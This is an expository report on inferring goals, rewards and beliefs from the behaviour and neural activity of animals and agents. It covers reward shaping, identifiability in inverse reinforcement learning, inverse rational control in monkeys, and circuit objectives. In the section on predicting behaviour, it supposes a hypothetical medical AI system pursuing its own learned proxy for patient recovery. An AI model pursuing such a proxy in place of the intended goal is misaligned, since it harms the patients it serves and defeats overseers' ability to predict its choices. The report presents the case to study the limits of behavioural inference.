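| Step | Prediction error, original reward | Prediction error, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.9 = 0 |
| B to C | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0 |
| B to A | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.19 |

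The two columns agree because shaping lowers the value of every state by exactly its potential, so V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). Substituting this into the formula for the prediction error gives:

δ′ = [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s) = δ

The potentials cancel at every step, whatever the potential or environment. If dopamine encodes prediction errors, recordings of it have the same ambiguity. A better decoder wouldn't remove it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that anything computed from an ambiguous signal is at least as ambiguous as the signal. Adding behavioural data wouldn't help either, because the behaviour is also the same.

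Recording from the first run, before the values have settled, can distinguish the two rewards only if the experimenter knows what the mouse expected before the experiment began. If a new mouse expects nothing anywhere, its first step from A to B gives a prediction error of 0 under the original reward and 0.45 under the shaped one. But a mouse with the original reward would also show 0.45 if it arrived with an expectation of 0.5 at B. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proves that such a pair of learners will have the same prediction error after every experience and the same probabilities of choosing each action.

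Prediction errors can also resolve a different ambiguity, when an action has an uncertain outcome. Suppose a lever opens one of two rooms with equal probability, and the run ends there. A reward of 1 in the left room and 0 in the right gives the lever the same value as a reward of 0.5 in both, so the mouse would press it equally often in either case. Skalse and colleagues call changing one such reward function into the other *S′-redistribution*. The prediction errors would be +0.5 and −0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second, so a recording could distinguish the two reward functions even though behaviour in this environment could not.

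### Recording value, and the problem of calibration

A recording of value could distinguish the original reward from the shaped one, since B is worth 1 under one and 0.5 under the other. Together with the prediction errors, it would even give the reward for each step the mouse takes:

r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

For the slip from B to A, this gives −0.19 + 1 − 0.81 = 0 under the original reward and −0.19 + 0.5 − 0.81 = −0.5 under the shaped one, as it should.

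Nobody knows in advance how many spikes per second correspond to a value of 1. An unknown scale and baseline would be manageable if they were the same everywhere. Suppose a cell's firing rate is ten times the value plus 2. Under the original reward, it would fire at 11, 12 and 2 spikes per second at A, B and C, and under the shaped reward at 11, 7 and 2. An experimenter who knew neither the 10 nor the 2 could still see whether firing rose or fell between A and B.

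An error that varies from place to place is much harder to deal with. If B is darker than the other squares and darkness lowers the cell's firing by 5 spikes per second, a mouse with the original reward will also produce 11, 7 and 2. Such an error has exactly the same form as a potential. Doubling the reward at C doesn't reveal the error, because the cell would then fire at 20 spikes per second at A and 17 at B whether the mouse had the shaped reward or the cell was sensitive to darkness.

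The experimenter therefore needs independent evidence of what the cell encodes. Training a decoder on values calculated from an assumed reward doesn't provide it. If the recorded population also contains information about place, as most large recordings would, the decoder could learn to output either 1 or 0.5 at B. Training the decoder without data from B and then testing it there would give better evidence, although a place-specific error could still distort its prediction.

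The difference between the two reward functions hardly matters for predicting behaviour in a corridor like this, but it does matter for working out what the mouse finds rewarding in itself, since only one of them makes arriving at B rewarding. It would also matter to engineers who wanted to copy an animal's reward function into a machine with a different discount factor.

### When the agent may not be rational

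So far we have assumed that the mouse is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward into actions, including any biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is short because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

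For the mouse that walks to C, possible explanations include:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for entering C | Picks the best action |
| −1 for entering C | Picks the worst action |
| 0 for everything | Produces the same walk whatever the reward |
| 1 for each step the mouse actually takes | Looks one step ahead and picks the best action |

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simple explanations doesn't favour the sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner. Any explanation of the walk contains enough information to reproduce it, and a few extra lines of code turn the walk into either of the last two rows, so those rows are always almost as simple as the simplest explanation available. Making the planner choose the worst action instead of the best and reversing the reward also takes only a few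 lines, so simplicity can't distinguish a mouse that likes C from one that hates it but always chooses badly.

The argument requires a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation a person would find sensible is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human preferences would have to include details like that.

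Behaviour can't rule out the mouse that hates C and always chooses badly, and neither can natural selection acting on behaviour, because that mouse would find food just as well as a normal one. Yet nobody seriously believes in it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who judge each other's motives must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, which they did not learn from observation alone.

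Most researchers assume something about the agent's rationality, so it matters how wrong that assumption can be before the inferred goals are wrong too. Skalse and Abate (2022) work this out for the standard models in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the model says that the agent always chooses optimally, any departure from it can make the inferred reward function wrong. The Boltzmann model leads to a reward function with the right best policies as long as the real agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. But for the reward function to rank all policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about how random the agent's choices are. The same is true of maximum-entropy IRL.

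For example, suppose a maze has two forks, one offering water or the nest and the other offering sugar or the nest. The mouse likes sugar far more than water, but its attention lapses, so it chooses its preferred option only 80% of the time at each fork. The Boltzmann model will give water and sugar the same reward, 1.39 more than the nest. From these rewards, we would correctly conclude that the mouse should avoid the nest at both forks, but wrongly conclude that missing the sugar would be no worse than missing the water.

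With any of the standard models, a researcher who assumes the wrong discount factor, or is wrong about how actions change the state, may infer the wrong best policies. Skalse and Abate find the result about the discount factor surprising, because researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily. In our corridor, a potential of 5 at B does not change the best policy for a mouse with γ = 0.9. But a mouse with γ = 0.5 and the same shaped rewards would gain 4.5 on entering B and lose only 2.5, after discounting, on going back to A, so it would do better to pace between A and B than to enter C.

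These results concern exact guarantees. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct answer, but leave the size of the error to later work. The problem disappears if the researcher knows that only one transition carries any reward, because the discount factor then doesn't affect which policy is best.

### Choosing the environments

Experimenters can learn more about a reward function by watching the same animal in several environments. If a mouse always takes the shortest path to square x, and that path passes through square y, its route doesn't show whether it likes y. Amin and Singh use a similar example to show that the experimenter can find out by moving the walls until x is far away and y is close, and seeing when the mouse starts to settle for y.

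They prove that an experimenter with complete control over the environment can identify the reward for every square, apart from the units, in a small number of experiments. The procedure has two stages:

1. Pair up the squares and let the agent choose, within each pair, whether to stay where it is or move to the other square. Half the squares drop out each time, until only the best is left. Find the worst square in the same way.
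2. At every other square, let the agent choose between staying and taking a gamble that leads to the best square with probability p and the worst square otherwise. If the best square is worth 1 and the worst 0, the agent switches from staying to gambling when p passes the reward for its own square. Each experiment halves the range in which that point can lie, for all the squares at once.

With d squares and a permitted error of ε, the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε). For 100 squares and an error of 0.01, it comes to about 21.

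Real experimenters can't send a mouse to any square with any probability they choose. Amin and Singh therefore also simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares in which the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. With a single maze, the error at the worst square averaged more than 5 for even the best of the many combinations they tried. They then chose each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and proved that this method needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible plan.

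The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The agent has to behave optimally in every new environment, whereas a real mouse would need time to learn each one. Rewards also have to depend only on which square the agent is in. This excludes the shaped reward in our corridor, where a mouse loses 0.5 if it arrives at A from B but nothing if it was already at A. More environments would not settle the ambiguity about planners, because a planner that always picks the worst action can do so in every maze. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, add that the assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

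### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

Even an observer who knows exactly what an agent is rewarded for may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for an agent that picks the action with the best expected result under its model of the world. The proof assumes that the agent has learned the true effects of its actions in the environment where the observer watches it.

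In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, X and Y. In the original environment, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. X works for all of these patients and Y for half of them. The system will now treat people who also take a drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at that level. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at that level, so X might work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and Y for anywhere from 20% to 80%.

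X could therefore be up to 80 percentage points better than Y or up to 40 points worse. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that agree on everything the observer has seen but recommend opposite treatments. The observer can't tell which model the system has learned, so can't predict which treatment it will choose. The range would be narrower if more patients had already had that level of blood pressure, or if the system had learned in several environments. If the observer knows that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any choice.

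The range widens when the reward is also uncertain. Suppose the system has learned to pursue its own proxy for recovery, which is present in at least 90% of patients who recover. Judged by the proxy, X could be anything from 82 points better to 64 points worse. If the proxy might be unrelated to recovery, behaviour puts no limit on the difference. We also can't tell from behaviour whether the system believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well had they belonged to another group.

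### What only the inside can show

Bellot and colleagues attribute this uncertainty to missing information about the mechanisms inside the agent. Despite their negative result, Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which inspecting those mechanisms might reveal a goal. In it, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet.

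She may want the money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests that he has the tens. These goals are opposites, yet both explain the call. If we could see that her decision procedure estimates her chances from the cards and that she calls when they are above one half, we would conclude that she wants the money. If we saw instead that it estimates them from Bob's manner and that she calls when they are below one half, we would conclude that she wants him to win.

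This only works if the quantity that looks like an estimate from the cards really is one. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the old problem of symbol grounding, and it is closely related to calibrating a value signal. An experimenter could make progress by changing the cards while keeping Bob's manner the same, to see which internal quantity changes, and then altering that quantity to see whether Alice still calls. Her behaviour in other situations, such as when she already knows Bob's hand, could also help. Recordings are most useful when the experimenter can't arrange such a situation.

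Causal tests also help assess the claim that the mouse hates C and always picks the worst action. If raising a signal for one option makes the mouse choose it more often, the signal works as a value in its decisions. Calling the signal a measure of badness that the mouse tries to maximise would only change its name.

Recordings have a stronger advantage when a desire never affects the agent's behavior. Imagine a mouse in which one group of cells responds to water and another to salt, but damage has cut the salt cells off from the areas that control its actions. No maze would reveal an interest in salt, because nothing the mouse does depends on it. A recording might still show the salt cells responding just as the water cells do. Something similar may happen in people who suppress certain wishes so thoroughly that they neither act on them nor mention them.

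It is debatable whether such a signal is a goal. If it could never affect a choice, it isn't part of the internal objective as defined earlier, because it doesn't direct the agent's choices at anything. A wish that is only blocked is different, because it could affect choices if the block were removed. The salt cells become much better evidence of a goal if reconnecting them makes the mouse walk to the salt. So even here, researchers can use the recording to decide what to test, but they need an intervention to get the rest of the evidence.

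### Does the goal depend on who describes it?

The arguments so far assume that there is a fact about the agent's goal, and are about whether the data could reveal it. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard dispute that assumption because they hold that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively.

One of their reasons is that a goal can always be described more finely. A mouse that heads for cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, cheese now, or just to stop being hungry. An experiment can separate two of these descriptions, for instance by replacing the cheese with another kind, but each can be divided again. The formal results above support this argument, since a reward function can be identified only relative to a set of candidates and assumptions about the planner, and researchers choose both. Once they have chosen, however,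 the data determine whether a candidate is ruled out.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't remove the problem, because different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to identify a network's task from its raw weights. Both linear and non-linear probes did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

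That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Sorting points into two classes is a very minimal example of a goal, and the probes used only the networks' weights, not the activations the networks produce when they run. Running each network on data from both tasks would probably have shown which one it had learned. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the failure may reflect the kind of probe they used. The result is a good reason to doubt that a probe trained on some networks will work on others, but it doesn't show that the networks contained nothing for a probe to find.

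Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. A mouse might learn to find cheese by searching for something yellow, in which case its brain wouldn't need to represent cheese itself. Two observers, one decoding "yellow" and the other "cheese", could both predict its path through the training maze. They would disagree about a maze with white cheese and a yellow block, and the mouse's choice there would show which description predicts better. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice, provided researchers state their modelling assumptions and apply the measures only where those assumptions are appropriate.

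## Separating what an animal wants from what it believes

A monkey opens a food box, finds it empty, and opens it again a moment later. It may want food so badly that a slim chance is worth the effort, or it may wrongly expect the box to refill within seconds. The IRL methods described so far assume that the animal knows how its world works, so they can attribute the second attempt only to a strong desire for food.

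Suppose the effort of pressing the button to open the box subtracts 0.3 from a monkey's reward. Monkey A values the food at 10 and thinks there is a 10% chance of finding it. Monkey B values it at 2 and thinks the chance is 50%. Both expect to gain 1 from a press, or 0.7 after subtracting the effort. If doing nothing is worth 0, both press exp(0.7) / (exp(0.7) + 1) ≈ 67% of the time under a Boltzmann policy. A third monkey that values the food at 2, thinks the chance is 60%, and has an effort penalty of 0.5 would press equally often.

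A and B become easier to tell apart if the experimenter looks at how waiting affects them. Suppose 10% and 50% are the chances they give for the box refilling in any one time step, and that food stays in the box once it arrives. After n steps, a monkey that expects refills with probability g believes there is food with probability 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ. Multiplying that by the value of the food gives what each monkey expects from its next press, before effort:

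| Steps since the box was empty | Monkey A | Monkey B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 2.0 |

A gets keener the longer it waits, whereas B levels off because it is soon almost sure that the food is there. But this comparison works only if we know what form their beliefs take. Another monkey might value food at 20 and think there is an even chance that an empty box is broken for good. At every step it would think food half as likely as A does, so its expected gains would match A's in every row. To tell this monkey from A, the experimenter would have to see what happens when a long wait ends with an empty box, because only this monkey would then have more reason to think the box is broken.

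### Inverse rational control

Inverse rational control (IRC) estimates an animal's desires and beliefs together by assuming that the animal makes the best choices it can, given what it believes. In Cashin-Garbutt's interview *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour* (2021), Xaq Pitkow, one of IRC's developers, defined "rational" as "optimal but for the wrong model". IRL usually solves only for the reward, while inverse optimal control, a related method from engineering, often takes the reward as given and solves for the animal's model of the world. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) set out the method and tested it on simulated behaviour, and *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (Wu, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) extended it to neural activity.

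The researcher first describes the experiment as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a task in which the agent can't see the whole state and has to infer it from clues. In the task Wu and colleagues simulated, food appears and disappears at random in two boxes. Each box shows one of five colours, and a redder colour means food is more likely. The agent can press a button to open the box beside it, walk towards the other box, or do nothing.

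The agent's *belief* is the probability it gives to each possible state. After taking action a and observing o, it updates that belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o|s′,a) Σ_s P(s′|s,a) b(s)

The sum predicts how the hidden state will have changed, and the first factor corrects the prediction using the new clue. The agent calculates both with its own parameters, which may be wrong. Wu and colleagues gave their simulated agent these errors:

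| Setting | True value | Agent's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per step that food appears, box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Chance per step that food appears, box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Chance per step that food disappears, box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Chance per step that food disappears, box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Two settings for the colours (closer means more ambiguous) | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.42 and 0.66 |

Just after the agent opens box 1, it knows that there is no food inside. If we ignore the colours, the true chance of food is 15% one step later and 0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 27% after two. The agent believes these chances are 20% and 34%. It overestimates the chance of food for the first eight steps and underestimates it afterwards, because the true chance levels off at 75% and the agent's belief at 67%. Colours can change a belief much faster. Under the true settings, the reddest colour is about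 five times as likely when there is food as when there isn't, so seeing it would raise a correct belief of 27% to 65%.

Next comes a whole family of policies. For every set of parameters θ, covering both the assumed rates and the costs and rewards, the computer finds the best policy for an agent with those parameters. The calculation is the one for Q-values in IRL, except that beliefs take the place of states:

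Q(b,a) = Σ_s b(s) r(s,a) + γ Σ_o P(o|b,a) max_a′ Q(b′,a′)

Wu and colleagues then made the policy slightly random, as in the Boltzmann model, with a parameter for how random it is.

Finally, the computer searches for the θ that makes the observed actions most probable. Nobody can observe the beliefs, so the search alternates between two stages. The first uses the current estimate of θ to infer which beliefs the agent probably held at each moment. The second adjusts θ to make the agent's actions, and the changes in those beliefs, more probable. The likelihood rises with each round until it reaches a peak, which may not be the highest one. The result is an estimate of the rates the agent assumes, its subjective costs, and its beliefs at every step.

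### The foraging test

The simulated agent gained 1 for food and 0.2 for resting in the middle, and lost 0.3 for each press and 0.4 for walking from one box to the other. Because the reward for food is fixed at 1, a hungrier agent would look like one with smaller penalties. From 5,000 time steps of actions and observations, IRC recovered parameters close to the agent's own, and its estimates of the agent's beliefs correlated strongly with the agent's actual beliefs. Wu and colleagues expected the remaining errors to shrink with more data.

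Wu and colleagues also simulated a second agent with the estimated parameters. It chose actions about as often as the first, spent similar shares of its time at each location, and waited about as long between presses. This confirms the fit, but monkeys A and B show that similar behaviour doesn't confirm the parameters. Wu and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their results, where a higher penalty for pressing compensated for a mismatch in the expected rates of food.

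The 2020 paper extended the test to neural data, which were also simulated. According to a talk summary on World Wide, a research seminar listing, the data came from an artificial neural network trained on a version of the foraging task. The method recovered the agents' internal model and reward function, and how the network's activity represented and updated beliefs. The agents' mistakes were of a kind the model allowed for, so the result is good evidence that the fitting works when its assumptions hold, but not that real monkeys satisfy those assumptions.

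### Using the fitted beliefs on neural data

*Rational thoughts in neural codes* divides the analysis of neural activity into encoding, recoding and decoding. Encoding is how activity represents a belief. To study it, the researcher fits a map between the recorded activity and the beliefs that IRC inferred from behaviour. In this report's terms, that map is a decoder trained on inferred beliefs.

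As with inferred rewards, such a map can pick up cells that encode something else. A neuron whose activity only reflected the time since the last press would track the growing belief that a box has refilled. A stricter test is recoding, which is how the represented belief changes from one moment to the next. If the neural estimate is 27% when the reddest colour appears, it should jump to about 65% for an animal with correct assumptions, or to whatever its own fitted assumptions imply. A neuron that only tracked time would not show this jump. In Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts*, Pitkow described the aim as checking that the modelled thoughts and the brain's representations of them change in parallel.

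In this three-part scheme, decoding is how the represented belief leads to action. The researcher can compare the policy that IRC found with the actions that follow each neural estimate of the belief. If the policy predicts a press at a belief of 60%, the monkey should tend to press when its neural activity indicates 60%, even when the behavioural model estimates 50%.

### Monkeys catching fireflies

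Much of the work on real animals uses a virtual-reality game in which a "firefly" flashes on the ground for about 0.3 seconds and the player steers to the spot with a joystick. The moving texture of the ground shows the player's speed, but there are no landmarks, so the player must track its position by adding up its own movements. The game poses the same puzzle as the food box. A monkey that stops short may think it has arrived, or it may have decided the last half-metre isn't worth the effort.

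Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) adapted IRC to this game in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*. Because positions and speeds vary continuously, the team could not list every belief and solve for the best action for each one. Instead, they trained a single pair of neural networks on the whole family of tasks, with the parameters θ as an extra input, and changed θ in every practice run. The experimenter can't know what the player saw, because noise in the player's nervous system distorts it, so the search for θ averages over 50 simulated versions of what the player might have seen. With 500 fireflies, each giving roughly 5 to 15 time points, the method closely recovered the parameters of a simulated player.

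Training used a discount factor of 0.99. If an animal discounts the future more steeply, the model is misspecified in the way Skalse and Abate warn about, and the error could show up as a false belief or an exaggerated cost.

In *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, Chen (2022) then applied IRC to real monkeys playing the game and described this as the method's first use on experimental data. The model includes each monkey's estimate of its position, its uncertainty, the amount of noise it assumes in its observations, and how it weighs rewards against actions. There are no true parameters for real monkeys, so the answers can't be checked against them as they were in simulation.

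Neural recordings offer a different check. Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical latent state computation in the male macaque posterior parietal cortex*, recorded from three monkeys in area 7a, which combines visual motion with other signals. They trained a linear decoder on the true distance and direction of the hidden target, without using IRC, and the decoder's estimates correlated with the true values at 0.66 on average.

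When a monkey stopped short, the decoder had underestimated the distance to the target by a median of 13 cm, and when a monkey overshot, it had overestimated the distance by 11 cm. From these errors alone, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues could tell undershoots from overshoots 69% of the time. If a monkey had knowingly stopped short because it didn't want to make the effort, its estimate of the remaining distance should have been accurate. The errors therefore suggest that at least some of the misses came from a mistaken belief rather than a lack of effort.

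Another possible explanation is that a decoder trained on distance partly relies on activity related to speed, since monkeys slow down as they approach a target. It would then output a short distance whenever a monkey slowed down early, whatever the monkey believed. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues also note that they would need causal interventions and recordings across the brain to rule out that area 7a gets its position signal from somewhere else.

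Their manipulations provide further evidence that the signal depends on the monkey's model of the world. In separate sessions they thinned out the ground texture, changed the sensitivity of the joystick, or nudged the monkey off course. They scored how stable each neuron's responses were across the change, from 0 (completely unstable) to 1 (perfectly stable). Responses to the target's relative position scored 0.72 with the thinner texture, but 0.53 after a nudge and 0.47 with the altered joystick. Responses to speed and hand movement were more stable. One would expect this if the position signal came from a learned model of how actions move the monkey, since the altered joystick makes that model wrong. A decoder trained under one condition may therefore decode the belief incorrectly under another.

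An artificial network of 100 units, trained only to steer to targets, also developed a signal for position. Errors in decoding position from its activity correlated with its stopping errors at 0.55, compared with 0.29 in the monkeys. So an agent can acquire something like a belief about a hidden variable because its task requires it, even if no one trains the agent to represent that variable.

Other firefly studies have looked for these signals elsewhere. *Self-motion perception and sequential decision-making* (2023) reviews simultaneous recordings from area MSTd, which processes visual motion, and the prefrontal cortex. The recordings suggest that both areas, and the coupling between them, may represent hidden variables such as the angle to the target. *Context-invariant beliefs are supported by dynamic reconfiguration of single unit functional connectivity* cut the density of the ground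 texture fiftyfold, so the monkeys had to rely more on what they had learned about the joystick. It links beliefs that stay the same at both densities to changes in how prefrontal neurons interact.

### Monkeys at the food boxes

In *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, Shahidi, Franch and colleagues (2024) ran a real version of the two-box task. Two monkeys walked freely between boxes 120 cm apart while a wireless device recorded from their prefrontal cortex. After a monkey collected food from a box, that box refilled at a random time, on average 10 to 30 seconds later depending on the schedule. The food then stayed until the monkey pressed the button. There was no colour cue, so the monkeys had to rely on elapsed time and their recent rewards.

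The monkeys seem to have learned that waiting helps. If a press failed after a wait of 3 to 5 seconds, the next wait was 10% longer than after a successful press. If it failed after more than 8 seconds, the next wait was 42% longer. Failures after long waits also made the monkeys more likely to switch boxes. Their reaction to failure therefore depended on how much food they had reason to expect, which fits a belief that the boxes refill better than it fits a fixed appetite for pressing.

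Shahidi and colleagues then extracted the parts of the neural activity that tracked the waiting time and each box's recent record. The true values of these variables were better than the neural signals at predicting whether the next press would produce food, but the neural signals were better at predicting whether the monkey would then stay or switch. Food depends on the actual state of the box, while the monkey can act only on its estimate of that state, so this is good evidence that the signals carry the monkey's estimate.

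The signals may reflect more than belief, though. If hunger also raised the activity, that alone would make the signals predict choices better than the true values do. Shahidi and colleagues checked for movement and found no significant difference in head, arm or eye movements between the periods before presses that led to staying and those before presses that led to switching. Checking for hunger would require varying how much the monkeys had eaten while keeping the waiting times the same.

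### When the animal isn't rational

IRC always returns the best-fitting rational agent, whether or not the animal is rational. Suppose a monkey presses 67% of the time at every step out of habit, however long it has waited. In the simple model at the start of this section, a monkey that believes the box refills instantly and values food at 1 and each press at -0.3 would behave identically. A researcher could fit the data perfectly and conclude that the monkey believes the box refills instantly, when it has no belief about refilling.

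Simple rules can also produce behavior that looks sophisticated. Shahidi and colleagues simulated one agent that left a box after a roughly fixed number of failures and used no information about timing or rates. Another used the true chance of food at both boxes and switched when the other box was better by enough to justify the walk. Both agents divided their presses between the boxes roughly in proportion to the food they got from each, a pattern called the matching law that many species follow. Checking whether a model reproduces this pattern would therefore not rule out either one.

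Pitkow told Cashin-Garbutt that researchers cannot assume that animals behave rationally, though they often do. He suggested that actions that look irrational in a laboratory may make sense in the wild, or may be the best that an animal with 100 neurons can manage. He said researchers should try hard to find the assumptions that explain such actions. But if researchers have enough freedom in choosing which beliefs to attribute to an animal, they can find a rational explanation for almost any behaviour, much as they can reconcile any behaviour with any reward by assuming a strange enough planner.

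Limits on computation, rather than false beliefs, could plausibly explain why an animal collects less reward than it could. In *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands*, monkeys chose between two options whose payoffs changed without warning. On a scale where random choice scores 50% and always knowing the better option scores 100%, they scored 59.4%. A realistic model, tuned to collect as much reward as possible, reached 68.6%. The monkeys may have accepted less reward to reduce mental effort, as the title suggests. Unless its model included the effort of thinking, IRC would have to attribute the gap to mistaken beliefs about rates or to unusual costs.

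Some methods do include such costs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes work on rational inattention, in which acquiring information about the state has a cost for the agent. The researcher tests whether any reward function combined with such a cost could explain the choices. This test is useful because the answer can be no, which means data can contradict the assumption that the agent is rational. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* separately estimates several sources of error in people who track a moving target with a cursor: how blurred their perception is, how costly they find movement, how variable their actions are and how their internal model differs from the true one.

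The model's assumptions about reward can also be wrong. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* (2026) could explain when foragers left a patch by letting the weight they gave to rewards vary with the average reward rate of their environment. The weight was higher in poorer environments. If a researcher held it fixed, a change in how much the animal cared about food could look like a change in what it expected to find.

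### Experiments that could expose a wrong model

The simplest way to remove the ambiguity is to let the animal see what it would otherwise have to guess. If a box has a transparent lid, the animal knows whether it contains food, so anything else that affects its choices must be its desires, its habits or the effort involved. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues did something similar by leaving the firefly visible on 10% of trials. On a measure where chance is 0.5 and perfect steering is 1, the monkeys scored 0.94 with the target in view and 0.88 without it. Uncertainty about position therefore accounts for some of their errors, and the rest must have another cause, such as imprecise hand movements.

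Experimenters can also change what the animal wants and what it believes one at a time. Feeding a monkey before the session should change its fitted costs and rewards but not its assumed refill rates. Changing how often the boxes refill should change the assumed rates but not the costs and rewards, once the monkey has had time to learn the new rate. If feeding the monkey appears to change its beliefs about the boxes, the fit has probably confused wants with beliefs. In *Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics*, Alefantis, Guo and colleagues developed a task that could support such tests. Freely moving monkeys forage among three patches with unpredictable rewards and uncertain cues.

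A stricter version would fit the model in one environment and predict behaviour in another without refitting. Our habitual monkey would fail if the experimenter doubled the food, because the rational model predicts that it should press 1 / (1 + exp(−1.7)) ≈ 85% of the time and the monkey would still press 67% of the time. The firefly game allows a similar test for a different shortcut, in which a player learns how long to hold the joystick for each distance and never tracks its own position. *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task* changed the joystick's sensitivity to find out whether players were integrating distance or time. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues conclude from such manipulations that monkeys update a belief about their position, though they may also plan some movements in advance.

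A causal test could show whether a neural signal encodes belief or desire. Suppose an experimenter artificially raises a signal that seems to represent the chance of food in box 1. In either case, the monkey should become more likely to open that box. The experimenter could then raise the signal while the monkey can see that the box is full. A stronger desire for the food would still make the monkey more eager to open the box, but a stronger belief should have almost no effect, because the monkey is already certain the food is there.

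## Inferring the objective from a circuit's own dynamics

The methods described so far start from something an animal does, such as releasing a lever or opening a box. Many brain circuits have no actions of that kind. A patch of retina takes in light and sends out spikes, but it makes no choices from which an experimenter could infer its preferences.

In *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, Chalk, Tkačik and Marre (2021) treat each neuron as an agent whose action at each moment is to fire or stay silent. Its state is the activity of the other neurons plus any external input, and its policy is the probability that it fires in each state. All the neurons share one reward function, which assigns a number to every pattern of activity across the circuit. Chalk and colleagues then use inverse reinforcement learning to look for the reward function that would make the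 observed firing optimal.

The method works even if no reward reaches the neurons, because the reward function only describes which patterns are useful for the circuit's job. It infers the circuit's behavioural objective from neural data, with the same reasoning used to infer a mouse's reward from its turns. The circuit's objective needn't resemble the animal's, since a retina might do the same job whether the mouse is seeking cheese or fleeing a cat.

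### Reward minus a coding cost

Chalk and colleagues assume that the circuit maximises its average reward minus a *coding cost*:

L = ⟨r(σ,x)⟩ − λ Σ_i I(σ_i; σ_/i, x)

Here σ is the pattern of firing and silent neurons, x is the external input, and the angle brackets mean an average over time. I is the mutual information between neuron i and both the input and the other neurons (σ_/i). It measures how closely the neuron's firing depends on them. The number λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this dependence. A neuron that fires at random with a fixed probability has no coding cost, and one that copies its neighbour perfectly has a high one. Like the randomness in a Boltzmann policy, the coding cost explains why neurons respond inconsistently even when one response is better.

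Take two neurons that each fire half the time. Suppose the circuit gets a reward of 2.77 whenever they agree, meaning that both fire or both are silent, and nothing when they disagree. With λ = 1, the trade-off looks like this:

| Time in agreement | Average reward | Coding cost | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 70% | 1.94 | 0.16 | 1.78 |
| 80% | 2.22 | 0.39 | 1.83 |
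| 90% | 2.50 | 0.74 | 1.76 |
| 95% | 2.63 | 0.99 | 1.64 |

The best compromise is for the neurons to agree 80% of the time. Beyond that, they would have to follow each other so closely that the extra penalty would outweigh the extra reward.

The optimal firing rule for any one neuron gives its odds of firing:

odds = [p_i / (1 − p_i)] × exp([V(fire) − V(silent)] / nλ)

The neuron's probability of firing departs from its average, p_i, according to how much more valuable the circuit's pattern would be if the neuron fired. If there is an external input, the values are averages over the input's possible next states. The number of neurons, n, appears because the model updates one randomly chosen neuron at a time, so each neuron has only a one in n chance of being updated at each step. For the pair above, when the neighbour is firing, the neuron's odds of firing are 1 × exp(2.77/2) = 4, or an 80%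 chance.

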